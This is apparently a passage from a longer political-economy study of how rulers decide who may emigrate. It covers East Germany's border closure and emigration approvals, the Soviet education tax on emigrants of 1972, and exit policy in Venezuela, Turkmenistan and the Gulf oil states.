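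*Time* was therefore right about pay, consumer goods and the treatment of a few scarce professions. It was mostly wrong about collectivization and policing, where the party accepted heavy losses to carry out its policies. In the terms of Clark and colleagues' model, the government depended on its doctors and engineers and made concessions to them, but it valued collective farming more than keeping farmers.

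### Why the government closed the border

The most direct evidence that labor mattered to the decision to close the border comes from a conversation between Ulbricht and Khrushchev in Moscow on 1 August 1961, less than two weeks before the closure. It is recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961).

Khrushchev brought up the engineers who had fled and offered to replace them with Soviet engineers, who he said would not run away. He offered laborers too, and Ulbricht replied that the East German leadership had already decided to ask Bulgaria and Poland for some. Ulbricht complained of heavy losses from flight and from border-crossers, people who lived in one half of Berlin and worked in the other. The official count of border-crossers was 75,000, but Ulbricht thought the true number was higher.

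The open border also limited what the government could do to the people who stayed. East Germans had two billion marks more to spend than the goods in the shops were worth. Ulbricht said the government had to freeze wages and raise some prices to close that gap, and could not solve the problem while the border was open. By his figures, West German wages had just risen by about 9 percent in a year, so an East German worker whose pay was frozen had an obvious reason to leave. Closing the border would stop the loss of workers and also reduce what the government had to offer those who remained.

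The plans for commuters also show a concern with keeping workers. About 14,000 people lived in West Berlin and worked in the East, many of them highly educated. Ulbricht intended to let them keep coming but to stop East Berliners from working in the West. A government that cared only about spies and Western influence would have had more reason to keep out the West Berliners.

The two leaders did not intend to say any of this in public. Khrushchev warned that an economic explanation would amount to admitting that East Germany could not compete, and insisted on a political one. *Construction of the Berlin Wall*, an account on Berlin's official website, records that on 12 August the East German government announced border controls against "hostile activity" from the West and described them as the kind every sovereign state had. The announcement is poor evidence of what the leaders wanted, because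 they chose its wording to conceal one of their reasons.

The political motives were still real, since Ulbricht also stressed them in private. His September letter to Khrushchev lists four gains from closing the border. It protected the country against military provocation and civil war, ended the "economic and cultural undermining" of East Berlin, defeated West German hopes of taking over the East, and restored the authority of the state. Ulbricht added that most neutral governments now accepted that the GDR existed. Recognition mattered a great deal because much of the world treated the GDR as a Soviet occupation zone, and the steady stream of refugees made recognition harder to obtain. In January Ulbricht had expected the West to use the flight as its most important argument in any negotiations over Berlin. Khrushchev also wanted to put pressure on the Western powers before signing a peace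 treaty.

The labor shortage also may not have determined when the Wall went up. Scherstjanoi and Sowart agree that the shortage was central to the case for the Wall but question whether it triggered the decision. At the end of June 1961, East German planners expected the workforce to shrink by more than 500,000 by 1965, after which the situation would ease. They were still considering higher wages in key industries, more foreign workers and more jobs for women, so they had evidently not concluded that a wall was the only solution.

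A reasonable reading is that losing workers through the open border badly hurt the economy, while the political damage and the crisis over Berlin made the leaders unwilling to keep it open. The documents of 1961 cannot show how much each motive mattered, because closing the border served all of them. After the Wall went up, the government had to decide which individuals could leave, and those decisions are better evidence of its motives.

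### Letting the pensioners go

The Wall stopped most emigration, especially by younger people. The number of refugees reaching West Germany fell from 207,000 in 1961 to 21,000 in 1962, while the share aged 65 or older rose from 7 to 26 percent. The number of older refugees therefore fell by about two-thirds, and the number of younger ones by more than nine-tenths. These figures include both people who escaped and people who had permission to leave. Older people were presumably less likely to escape, so most of the difference probably reflects whom the government allowed to leave.

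Departures then settled at a lower level but never stopped. German History in Documents and Images' *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)* lists between 11,000 and 43,000 a year from 1963 to 1983. Even with the wall in place, departures the government permitted outnumbered illegal ones by more than five to one.

On 9 September 1964 the government went further and decided to let pensioners, meaning men over 65 and women over 60, visit relatives in the West for up to four weeks a year. Deutschlandmuseum's *Freedom of travel for East German pensioners* explains that they needed an invitation from a West German relative, and that pensioners without family there had to wait another 20 years to do the same. Almost a quarter of a million people traveled in the first two months, although the government could not be sure that any of them would return.

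Western journalists thought the new rule was meant to save money. Time's 1964 report *East Germany* said Ulbricht had already saved nearly $45 million in pensions and medical care by letting 70,000 old and sick people emigrate since the Wall went up. The new rule would give three million more "unproductive" citizens a chance to leave, and the state could stop supporting those who left.

Deutschlandmuseum, a history museum in Berlin, doubts this explanation. It says that East German pensions were low and did not rise with earnings, so the savings would have been minimal, and that few old people would have wanted to leave their children behind. *Time*'s figures support the first point, since $45 million spread over 70,000 people comes to about $640 each for a period of up to three years. Emigration statistics support the second. Arrivals in West Germany fell from about 42,000 in 1964 to 30,000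 in 1965 and 24,000 in 1966, so the great majority of the visiting pensioners must have gone home. If the government had hoped to get rid of three million people, the policy failed, yet the government kept it.

The argument about labor does not depend on whether East Germany wanted to save money on pensions. The government may have wanted to please families, improve relations with West Germany or win some goodwill. Whatever its motive, it was willing to risk losing pensioners but not their children, as one would expect if what it mainly lost when someone left was the work that person would have done.

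Pensioners were the freest people to leave East Germany, but their pensions fell behind everyone else's earnings. This fits the prediction that people a ruler can easily spare may gain the freedom to leave without gaining any bargaining power. The evidence is only suggestive, because other things kept pensions low and most pensioners did not want to move. In the 1950s, by contrast, the state gave doctors favors because it could not spare them, and for the same reason it was anxious to stop them leaving.

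### What 540 applications reveal

Journalists and historians long suspected that communist governments let old and troublesome people leave but kept useful ones. This was hard to prove from a list of emigrants, because a group might appear on it more often either because the government preferred to release them or because they were keener to go. Testing the suspicion also requires data on unsuccessful applicants. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) provides such a test using East German records.

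East Germany also suits such a test because West Germany automatically admitted East Germans and gave them citizenship, so the outcome of an application reflects what the East German authorities wanted, not what a receiving country wanted. The authorities also took these decisions seriously. Local councils interviewed applicants and passed promising cases to the Stasi. After 1983, the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, had to approve successful applications personally, except those from pensioners and people joining family members, which lower-level officials could decide.

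Michel and colleagues began with a list of 27,856 files from East Berlin that were open at some point between 1980 and 1989. They drew 600 at random, matching the sample to the full list on the number of open cases and the share of approvals each year. Of these, 540 were emigration applications, totaling more than 20,000 pages. Privacy rules forbade copying, so research assistants read each file in the archive and recorded its contents by hand.

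They coded the main variables as follows:

- Approval meant formal permission to emigrate. An application counted as rejected if the applicant withdrew it or if it was still open when the regime collapsed in November 1989, because officials often refused people by never answering them.
- Active opposition meant that the file recorded some hostile act, such as joining an opposition group, protesting, contacting a Western politician or journalist, or quitting a job or the party for political reasons. Private grumbling did not count. About 19 percent of applicants had done something of this kind by their first application.
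- Occupational class ran from 0 for the unemployed, through manual and skilled workers, to 3 for professionals.
- Elderly meant over 60.
- Punishment meant that the authorities responded to the application by imprisoning the applicant or placing them under surveillance.

The authorities approved 29 percent of first applications, and 54 percent of applicants got out in the end. To separate the influences on these decisions, Michel and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. Their main results for first applications are these:

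| Applicant | Chance of approval | Chance of punishment for applying |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly, compared with everyone else | Just above 60 percent, against about 25 percent | Much lower |
| Professional, compared with unemployed | Less than half as high | 18 percentage points lower |
| Any active opposition, compared with none | 12 percentage points higher | 16 percentage points higher |
| The most threatening kinds of opposition, compared with none | 20 percentage points higher | 23 percentage points higher |

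The first two rows support the labor explanation. Old people left most easily, and professionals had the most difficulty. But the authorities punished professionals less for trying to leave, which Michel and colleagues take as a sign that officials wanted to keep them at work. Imprisoning a surgeon would deprive a hospital of a worker just as emigration would. In one file, an official objected that losing a doctor or nurse would seriously harm the lives of sick citizens.

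These estimates rest on small numbers. About 7 percent of the applicants were elderly (fewer than 40 people) and just over 5 percent were professionals (about 30 people). The model also treats occupational class as a single scale, so the figure for professionals depends partly on the difference between manual and skilled workers. All the applicants lived in East Berlin, where the government was especially nervous.

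Two results fit the labor explanation less well. After controlling for occupation, Michel and colleagues found that an applicant's level of education made no clear difference to the decision, and neither did working in government, social services, farming or manufacturing. They had expected the regime to guard graduates and strategic industries most closely. They suggest that officials wanted to keep professionals of every kind and cared about people's jobs, not their degrees. The sample may also have been too small to reveal differences between industries. Either way, the regime does not seem to have calculated each person's economic value very precisely.

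People who gave economic reasons for wanting to leave, such as bad housing or dissatisfaction with their work, had a lower chance of approval than others. This makes sense because officials could address these complaints themselves. They usually responded to an application by pressing the applicant to withdraw it, and they often promised a better job or home as well. One family applied in 1986, received a new home and withdrew the application at once. Even though people could not leave without the state's permission, applying to leave could still give them a little leverage.

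### Getting rid of opponents

In the model, active opponents of the regime were about one and a half times as likely to get permission to leave as other applicants of similar age and occupation, so the need for labor does not explain their better chances.

The regime had adopted this approach deliberately. In 1976 the interior minister said in private that the state should let out hostile people who kept asking to leave, to limit the political damage they did at home. A secret directive in 1977 told officials to consider whether an applicant's motives were genuine, whether attempts to discipline them had worked and how other would-be emigrants might react. Mielke gave the Stasi leadership a blunter reason for releasing political prisoners, saying they were a nuisance and were "eating our food".

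L, the government's gain from keeping a citizen, could be negative for a committed opponent, even one who was a good electrician. The government then had no reason to offer such people anything to stay. They could instead hope to win permission to leave by causing trouble.

This created a problem for the regime, because people who only wanted to emigrate might start opposing it to qualify. Michel and colleagues argue that officials discouraged this by putting opponents through surveillance, interrogation, demotion or prison before letting them go, so that only the most determined would persist. Consistent with this, opposition had a larger effect for people who had applied before, and nearly three times as large an effect for fourth and later applications as for first ones. Opponents who were allowed to leave had waited 2.7 years on average.

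Money could have produced the same pattern, since West Germany sometimes paid for the release of East Germans, especially political prisoners. But the researchers found references to payments in only about 2 percent of their files, and leaving those cases out did not change the results significantly. The effect of opposition on approval also remained when they excluded 1984, when the government let an unusually large number of people leave, and 1989, when the regime was collapsing.

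East Germany did hold people back because it needed their work, and it released many whose work it did not need. But it would let a useful worker go to get rid of an opponent, and it also held people for reasons that had little to do with their jobs. Its rules did not allow emigration by police officers, members of the security services, debtors, men who had not done their military service, or anyone who knew state secrets. Applicants who would leave close family behind also seem to have been less likely to be approved, though only some of the tests found this. Officials worried that emigrants would stay in touch with the people they had left and encourage them to follow.

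## What did the Soviet tax on educated emigrants show about the price of a departure?

East German officials decided whom to keep without ever publishing a price list, but the Soviet Union published one. From August 1972, it charged emigrating graduates for the cost of their education. Most of the people affected were Jews hoping to go to Israel, which was willing to take them. If the fee reflected what the state lost when a graduate left, it is a rare case of a ruler putting a figure on lost labor.

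### A bill for schooling

The decree of 3 August applied to every citizen moving permanently to a non-socialist country. It covered university courses, graduate work, medical internships and academic degrees, according to the text in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Full Texts of Visa Fee Laws*. A second decree let officials waive some or all of the fee in exceptional cases. A graduate who moved to Poland owed nothing, even though the Soviet economy also lost that person's work.

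The fees below come from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Emigres Are Forced to Refund Costs of Education to Soviet Government*. The last column compares them with a wage of 140 roubles a month, roughly the average.

| Education | Fee in roubles | Years of average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities institute | 4,500 | 2.7 |
| Polytechnic | 7,700 | 4.6 |
| School of art or music | 9,600 | 5.7 |
| University | 12,200 | 7.3 |
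| University and a scientific institution | 17,600 | 10.5 |
| Professor | 19,400 | 11.5 |

A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 roubles, about seven years' pay at the usual wage of 130 to 150 roubles a month. Each adult also paid 900 roubles to give up Soviet citizenship and obtain the exit visa, so a couple with two such degrees needed 26,200 roubles. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *New Exit Fees Represent Debt for Schooling*, the authorities gave people with visas two or three weeks to find the money.

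Soviet higher education was free, and the government said that educated emigrants should repay what theirs had cost. "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel," an official said in Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?* (1972).

### Could a graduate work off the debt?

If the fee was a debt for schooling, graduates should have been able to work it off. According to Time, Soviet officials conceded that a graduate's labor repaid the expense within four or five years. That winter the deputy interior minister, Boris Shumilin, said the authorities waived the fee for older emigrants and reduced it for others according to how long they had worked, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Such a fee would closely match the labor the state lost, since it would be highest for a new graduate and zero for a pensioner. East Germany also let pensioners leave easily.

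Some graduates did receive reductions. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by the emigration activist Yuly Kosharovsky, gives the sums collected, as later read out by the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In 1972, 912 graduates paid 4,427,000 roubles, or about 4,850 each. In the first two months of 1973, 393 graduates paid 1,561,375 roubles, or about 3,970 each. The second average is below the lowest fee in the table, so some of these people must have paid a reduced rate.

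Other facts don't fit the idea of a debt well. Soon after the decree, Finance Ministry officials told Jewish families that educated Jews owed society a debt they could never repay. The fee rose with academic rank, so professors started with the largest bills although they had often worked the longest. The family of Benjamin Levich, an eminent electrochemist, would have had to pay more than 100,000 roubles. Emigrants also left behind pensions and property that Vladimir Mash, an economist at Moscow State University, valued at more than the fee.

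The waivers sometimes depended more on American politics than on how long an emigrant had worked. Activists in Moscow said most of the exempted emigrants had received their visas just before the November 1972 American presidential election. On another occasion the authorities let 44 educated Moscow Jews leave without paying. They invited Western reporters to the interviews and had a television crew film them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Congressional Leaders Predict Passage of Jackson Amendment*.

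### Who left and who had to stay

The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had assumed that most Jewish emigrants were educated people from the big cities. Brezhnev asked the KGB, the security service, for a study, which the Politburo considered on 20 March 1973. The study found that only about 13 percent of the emigrants had a higher education, according to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*, though the counts in the same article give closer to 11 percent. The graduates who left in 1972 included 1,162 engineers, but only 30 people had advanced degrees. Most applicants were sales clerks or worked in minor trades.

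The state charged people with scarce skills and let many others go, which seems to support the labor explanation, but the study counted only those who emigrated, not everyone who wanted to. Officials claimed to approve 95.5 percent of applications. In *Brezhnev's Figures on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the American diplomat Theodore Eliot concluded that this figure almost certainly left out applications the authorities had refused to accept.

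Many graduates probably never applied. People who wanted to emigrate had to announce their plans at work, where colleagues discussed the case at a meeting. The Forward notes that this brought more stigma in Russia than in Georgia or the Baltic republics. Between 1970 and 1972, 261 of every 1,000 Jews in Georgia left, while only six of every 1,000 in and around Moscow applied. The tax can explain only part of the low share of graduates, because it was in force for less than five months of 1972.

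Visa refusals are better evidence that skills mattered. *Negotiations in Central Committee, May 1976* (1976), published in the underground journal A Chronicle of Current Events, gives a shortened transcript of a February 1976 meeting between six Jewish activists and two officials at the party's Central Committee. Vitaly Rubin, a scholar of ancient Chinese philosophy, said the authorities had refused him a visa because he was a "valuable specialist". Albert Ivanov, the senior official, asked whether a country with two such scholars could let both leave. He also asked what would happen to a clinic if 70 percent of its doctors were Jewish and all wanted to emigrate at once. Ivanov's clinic example is a serious argument about labor, but Rubin's case suggests that officials could call almost anyone valuable.

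The state also wasted the skills of people it kept. Refuseniks, people who had been refused exit visas, wrote from Kiev that most of them had lost their jobs. Ivanov said the state would not give a higher education to anyone who wanted to go to Israel, and colleges expelled some young people who had applied to emigrate, who then became liable for military service. A government that keeps an engineer in the country but has her dismissed loses her work, though it may still frighten her colleagues out of applying to leave. East Germany was more lenient with its professionals.

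### A price, a deterrent or a ransom?

Clark and colleagues' game has no exit fee, but adding one shows how much a fee can reveal about a ruler's need for workers. Call the fee f, and assume that it is worth as much to the ruler as it costs the emigrant. With a closed border, the ruler gains L from keeping a citizen and pays k to guard her. It would rather sell her permission to leave if f is greater than L − k. She will pay only if f is less than E, her gain from leaving. A sale is therefore possible only if

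L − k < f < E.

Suppose again that k = 0.2 and E = 0.4. A specialist worth 1.5 to the ruler cannot buy her way out, because the ruler would want more than 1.3 and she would pay less than 0.4. The ruler would be willing to let someone worth only 0.1 leave for nothing, but could still charge that person almost 0.4 if it knew how much they wanted to go. So a ruler who no longer needed anyone's work might keep selling exit visas for the money, and a high fee is weak evidence that a ruler needs the people who pay it.

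The refuseniks thought the fee was meant to stop educated Jews from leaving rather than to raise money, and that if they had managed to pay it, the authorities would have added more charges or restrictions. The Wende Museum chapter also points out that the state printed its own roubles and set its own prices. A payment in roubles would therefore have done little to help it replace an engineer. Deterrence is compatible with a labor motive, since an unaffordable fee keeps engineers at home as effectively as a ban. It is also compatible with a political motive, since the fee was part of a campaign against Jewish activists.

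Members of Congress suspected that the Soviet government wanted ransom from American Jews, who could pay in dollars. At the exchange rate the Jewish Telegraphic Agency used, 12,200 roubles was $13,542. But by the end of February 1973 the tax had raised only about $6.6 million in total at that rate, a small sum for a government negotiating a major trade deal.

Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, later said that Moscow taxed emigration to repair relations with Egypt, which had expelled its Soviet advisers (Richard Nixon Foundation, *Kissinger*). This cannot fully explain the tax, because rumors of an education fee had begun in the autumn of 1970, before the expulsion. But it may be partly right, because when Brezhnev told the Politburo that specialists should not leave, he added that he did not want to quarrel with the Arabs.

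### Why the state stopped collecting

The Soviet government wanted most-favored-nation status, which would have given its exports the same low American tariffs as most other countries' goods. Congress had to approve the change. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment to deny that status and trade credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson formally introduced it on 16 March 1973 with the support of about three-quarters of the Senate, and the Politburo met four days later.

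In the transcript of that session, Brezhnev complained that officials had been slow to carry out earlier instructions to let people go without paying. He said the state could either make money from emigrants or pursue its policy toward the United States, and asked, "Why do we need this million?" Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned that doctors and engineers were leaving and that even academicians were applying to go. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said the state should not release people it did not want to let go. Brezhnev agreed, and wanted to keep mid-level specialists as well as academicians. But he thought it foolish to damage relations with Washington by charging an old woman for her degree.

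The authorities stopped collecting the fee that week but never repealed the decree. Brezhnev preferred to instruct officials orally, and worried that some might blurt out that the change was tactical. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces messages of 30 March and 10 April in which the Soviet government assured Washington that it was using its power to exempt emigrants from the fee and that the exemption had no time limit.

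Kissinger later credited quiet diplomacy for ending the tax and thought the amendment unwise. But that April he had told American Jewish leaders that the administration had already used the trade legislation effectively against the tax. The Politburo transcript also suggests that the legislation mattered, since Brezhnev kept returning to Jackson's amendment.

Congress had raised k, the penalty for obstructing emigration, without changing L, the value of emigrants' work. That was enough to end the fee, but officials still selected who could leave. In March 1973 the authorities exempted 55 graduates, 46 of them in Moscow, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Education Tax Waived for 55 Soviet Jews in March*. Only two graduates left Kiev that month. Officials there also refused many people without degrees, and told one family that their collective farm opposed their leaving.

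Soviet leaders still wanted to keep educated workers many years after the fee ended. In January 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Kissinger, "We only fight against the brain drain," and said that dissidents could all go to America. The conversation appears in the Center for History and New Media's *Soviet Dissidents and the "Brain Drain"*.

The trade threat worked less well once Congress had carried it out. The amendment became law in January 1975, along with a separate $300 million limit on credits, which left the Soviet Union little to gain by cooperating. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement and made emigration harder. The Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights* shows that visas for Israel fell from 34,780 in 1973 to 20,200 in 1974 and 13,209 in 1975, so the decline began before the law took effect. Emigration later recovered. The Forward's *'American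 Concern' Enabled Exodus* gives a yearly average of 20,516 emigrants for 1971–1974 and 18,271 for 1975–1978, and a total of 51,320 for 1979.

The activists influenced the Soviet government through Congress. They won cheaper permission to leave, but nothing in the Politburo's discussion suggests that its members meant to govern better so that educated Jews would want to stay.

### Taxing emigrants after they leave

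A state can tax skilled emigrants without stopping them at the border. In 1972, the year of the Soviet decree, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed that skilled migrants from poor countries pay an extra tax on what they earned in rich ones. An early version set the rate at 15 percent of income, and a later one set it at 10 percent for ten years, or about one year's foreign pay in total. The Soviet fee was about seven years' pay at home, due before the emigrant had earned anything abroad.

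Bhagwati (1979), in *International Migration of the Highly Skilled*, gives several reasons for the tax. Emigrants gain a great deal, while the people they leave behind may lose. Rich countries admit few migrants, so part of migrants' higher pay is a windfall. Many migrants also keep their nationality, and often their vote, without paying tax at home. Speranta Dumitru (2012), in *Skilled Migration*, rejects the tax and the claim that people owe it because the public paid for their education. Dumitru argues that social justice is compatible with the right to leave but conflicts with restrictions on movement.

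Collecting the money is difficult. Bhagwati's original plan needed help from tax authorities in the receiving countries, as Maurice Schiff's *Brain Drain, Education Subsidy and the Bhagwati Tax* (2026) explains. Bhagwati later suggested that poor countries tax their own citizens abroad, as the United States does. The Soviet Union could not do this with emigrants to Israel, because it required them to give up their citizenship. Its demand for payment in advance therefore does not prove that it wanted to keep people in, though the size of the bill and the few weeks allowed for paying it are harder to explain any other way. Bhagwati's tax also depends on what emigrants earn, so it would raise little from people whose work was worth little anywhere.

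## Do governments that live on oil let people leave?

East Germany and the Soviet Union depended on their citizens' work, so they are weak evidence of how rulers behave when they don't need it. No country has reached full automation, and the closest existing cases are rentier states such as the big oil exporters, whose governments live largely on resource revenue. If rulers close borders to keep labor, these governments should care less than others about who leaves. And if departures influence rulers only through lost labor, emigration should have little effect on how these governments rule.

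Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* uses the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi's definition of rent as income that comes from abroad, takes little work to earn and goes mainly to the government. In Iraq, crude oil makes up 97 percent of exports and 90 percent of state income, but extracting it employs only a small share of the workforce. Taxes in the Gulf monarchies bring in less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies. Countries without much oil can also live partly on rent. Egypt charges ships to use the Suez Canal, and in 2024 it agreed to sell a large piece of its northern coast for $35 billion to investors led by an Abu Dhabi fund.

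A ruler who lives on oil money can lose a citizen without losing much revenue, and may even save money. The Iraqi government employs about 40 percent of the country's workers and pays them roughly twice what private firms do. Daoud regards these jobs as a way to hand out oil money and buy loyalty, not as payment for productive work. If a government employee emigrates, the state saves a salary but loses whatever loyalty it was buying. So L, the government's gain from keeping a citizen, may be low in a rentier state but isn't necessarily.

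### Does oil income open borders?

Most governments that restrict exit are autocracies. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks country specialists to rate political conditions around the world. By its ratings, 79 percent of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' freedom to go abroad at least somewhat, compared with 4 percent of democracies. Norway, a democracy, has exported oil for half a century and lets anyone leave. Finding out what oil does therefore requires comparing autocracies with one another.

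Sitaula (2025), in *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared each of 120 autocracies with itself over time, using 4,460 yearly observations from 1946 to 2010. The outcome is V-Dem's rating of citizens' freedom to leave. Specialists choose a category from 0 (hardly anyone may leave) to 4 (the state barely restricts leaving), and V-Dem converts their answers to a finer scale. On that scale, Sitaula's observations range from −3.9 to 2.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. About 9 percent of the observations are in the most closed category and 19 percent in the most open.

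Sitaula's statistical model gives every country its own baseline, so permanent features such as geography cannot explain the results. The estimates show whether leaving a country became easier or harder as other things about that country changed. The table restates the main estimates for changes of a realistic size, assuming that GDP is in thousands of dollars and fuel output is in dollars, as the size of the estimates implies.

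| Change within a country | Change in freedom to leave, in points |
|---|---|
| Less repression, by one standard deviation | +0.61 |
| More co-optation (winning people over with favors), by one standard deviation | +0.13 |
| More power in the hands of one leader, by one standard deviation | −0.20 |
| $10,000 more GDP per person | +0.14 |
| $10,000 more oil, gas and coal output per person | −0.09 |

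How repressive a government is matters most, by a wide margin, to whether it lets people leave. Sitaula's example is the Dominican Republic under Rafael Trujillo, who combined state terror with almost total control of exit. Kyrgyzstan after independence relied more on favors to influential people and let large numbers leave to work abroad. But some very repressive rulers also let people leave. In 1980 the Cuban government allowed about 125,000 people to sail for the United States within about five months, partly to get rid of dissidents.

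The results for personal rule are less clear because they depend on the measure. Exit is harder where one leader holds most of the power, but a yes-or-no label for personal dictatorships is weakly associated with easier exit. The measure of concentrated power is probably the better guide, because the yes-or-no label counts North Korea as a party regime.

Sitaula found that governments with more fuel income tended to restrict exit more, having expected the opposite. The suggested explanation is that oil-rich regimes have the means to restrict emigration, and that they want to keep skilled people and stop opponents from organizing abroad. A desire to keep skilled people would count against the view that oil money makes rulers indifferent to labor.

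The association is small, however. Only the richest producers extract $10,000 worth of fuel per person. An oil boom normally also raises GDP, and GDP is linked to freer exit strongly enough to cancel the link between fuel and closed borders. On these figures, a country that strikes oil should keep about the same exit policy.

Oil money might still tighten borders, mostly by helping rulers become more repressive and more powerful. Sitaula's estimate for fuel is about three times as large in models that leave out both repression and the concentration of power, which is what we would expect if this were true. But some other factor could lie behind all of these changes.

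Separate data support a link between oil and repression. Across 141 states between 1977 and 1999, governments that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel were more likely to kill, torture, abduct and imprison people unlawfully. This held after accounting for democracy, income, population, war and earlier repression. Being an oil exporter made a government about 6 percentage points less likely to score 2 on a scale of abuse from 0 to 8, and about 6 points more likely to score 4. Using oil and gas income per person as the measure gave similar results, but they weakened after adjusting for conditions particular to the Middle East and North Africa.

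The likely reason is that a state that lives on oil loses much less revenue than one that lives on taxes when it imprisons or kills people and makes the rest less willing to pay. According to the argument about automation, a ruler who doesn't need people's work will let them leave. But such a ruler can also treat them worse without losing much, which gives more of them a reason to flee and makes what they might say abroad more damaging.

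Rulers also seem to care where emigrants go. Miller and Peters used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. They estimated how many people each country could expect to lose, and to which destinations, based on its geography and its social and economic conditions. Using expected instead of actual departures reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of an exit policy for its causes. Autocracies whose emigrants were expected to go disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted exit more. Where many people were expected to leave for economic reasons, rulers restricted exit less and stayed in power longer. An oil state surrounded by democracies might therefore restrict exit more than a poor autocracy whose workers go to other autocracies.

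### Millions leave Venezuela

Venezuela is the clearest case of a mass departure from an oil state. Nearly eight million people, about a quarter of the population, have left, most of them since 2015 and most for Colombia, Peru and other Latin American countries. The government of Nicolás Maduro made leaving difficult. Passports were scarce and expensive, and the government closed the main crossings to Colombia for long periods and cancelled some critics' passports. But it never seriously tried to keep the population in.

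Venezuela's government also did not govern much better in order to keep people. From about 2019 it loosened price controls and tolerated the use of dollars, but hyperinflation and American sanctions are enough to explain those changes. Political repression continued. Maduro stayed in power until January 2026, when American forces captured him. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and much of the same government remained.

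Emigration may have helped Maduro to survive. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, little research has examined emigration by people unhappy with their country's politics, but some scholars think it releases pressure and makes uprisings less likely. Emigration also removed voters, since only about 69,000 of the several million voting-age Venezuelans abroad were on the electoral roll for the 2024 presidential election. But many who stayed also opposed him. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from polling stations showed Maduro losing by a wide margin, and he kept office by declaring victory and arresting protesters.

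Venezuela is an imperfect example of a country whose ruler can do without workers, because people left in large numbers while the state was running out of oil revenue. The price of oil fell in 2014, and the country's oil output later collapsed. Maduro's government had a reason to welcome departures, since each one left one person fewer to supply with subsidized food. But the state oil company also lost engineers it seems to have badly needed, because the government had little left to offer them.

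The government now says it wants people back. In November 2026, Rodríguez met the head of the United Nations migration agency to discuss voluntary returns, according to CiudadCCS's *Presidenta lidera encuentro con directora de migraciones de la ONU*. *Jorge Rodríguez convoca al retorno de migrantes con plan Venezuela Renace* (Salazar, 2026) reports that the president of the National Assembly promoted the return plan as a way to reunite families and create productive opportunities for young people. A country trying to rebuild its economy may well need young workers, but returning emigrants are also good publicity.

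It is not clear that the emigrants have won anything by leaving. Barraez (2026) reports in *El retorno no basta* that the rights group Laboratorio de Paz complained that the migration agency's head had said nothing about political and legal guarantees for people who fled abuses. Maduro had also started a scheme in 2018 to fly emigrants home, without making the country safer for his critics. It is much easier for a government to want people back, or to say it does, than to change the conditions that made them leave.

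### Turkmenistan keeps people in

Turkmenistan lives largely on natural gas, most of which it sells to China, and it makes it hard for people to leave. The government abolished exit visas in early 2004, when it faced trade penalties under the same American amendment that helped to end the Soviet education tax. But officials have continued to take people off flights, often without giving a reason, and they keep lists of citizens who may not travel. In 2018 exile media reported that border officers were turning back people under 40.

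Turkmenistan's government has also tried to block its citizens from entering Turkey, where hundreds of thousands of them are thought to have gone to work. Turkey had been one of the few countries they could enter without a visa, but it ended visa-free entry for them in September 2022 at Turkmenistan's request.

As leaving Turkmenistan became harder, living there became more expensive. Households had received free allowances of gas, electricity and water since the 1990s, but the government abolished them at the start of 2019, after several years of low gas revenue. A government that feared losing its citizens might have kept the allowances or found a less expensive way to make staying attractive. In terms of the game with a closed border, Turkmenistan's rulers behaved as though keeping people was worth the expense of guarding the border but not worth a concession.

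Labor may still be part of the reason. Barring people under 40 from leaving resembles East Germany's practice of keeping the young while letting pensioners go. The Turkmen state has long made teachers, doctors and other public employees pick cotton in the autumn or pay someone else to do it, and young men owe military service. But the government might have kept the same policy even if it needed neither cotton pickers nor conscripts, because mass emigration contradicts the official picture of a prosperous nation and because some Turkmens in Turkey have protested against the government. Each of these motives is a reason to restrict emigration, so the case cannot show which matters most.

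Neither Venezuela nor Turkmenistan follows the pattern that Miller and Peters found. Most Venezuelan emigrants went to democracies, but their government left the border fairly open and did not become democratic. Turkmens have gone mainly to Turkey and Russia, where they are less likely to come to want free elections, yet their government still obstructs emigration. The pattern is an average across many countries, so two exceptions do not refute it, but they are a reason not to use it to predict any one ruler's policy.

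### Citizens and foreign workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies allow a closer comparison because two groups live there under the same ruler. Citizens often hold government jobs that add little to output, while foreigners do most of the other work. *Tyrants and Migrants*, an article on 13 relatively wealthy autocracies since the Second World War, explains that when a ruler shares out oil money, citizens have less reason to take low-skilled jobs, so the country admits migrants to do them. Autocrats without such income cannot afford this, so they offer their people wages instead and keep migrant workers out.

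In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and an even larger share of the workforce. Qatari citizens can mostly travel as they please, although unmarried women under 25 need a male guardian's permission. Foreign workers long needed their employer's permission to leave the country under *kafala*, the system that ties a migrant's legal status to an employer. As the labor explanation predicts, Qatar restricted exit more for foreigners, whose work it needed, than for citizens, whose work it could spare.

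The match is not perfect, because the employer usually decided whether a worker could go. An employer who had paid to recruit someone might want that money back, or might withhold the permit as leverage in a wage dispute. The state needed a huge number of foreign workers, but it could quickly replace any one of them from abroad, which helps to explain why they had so little influence even while they were building the country.

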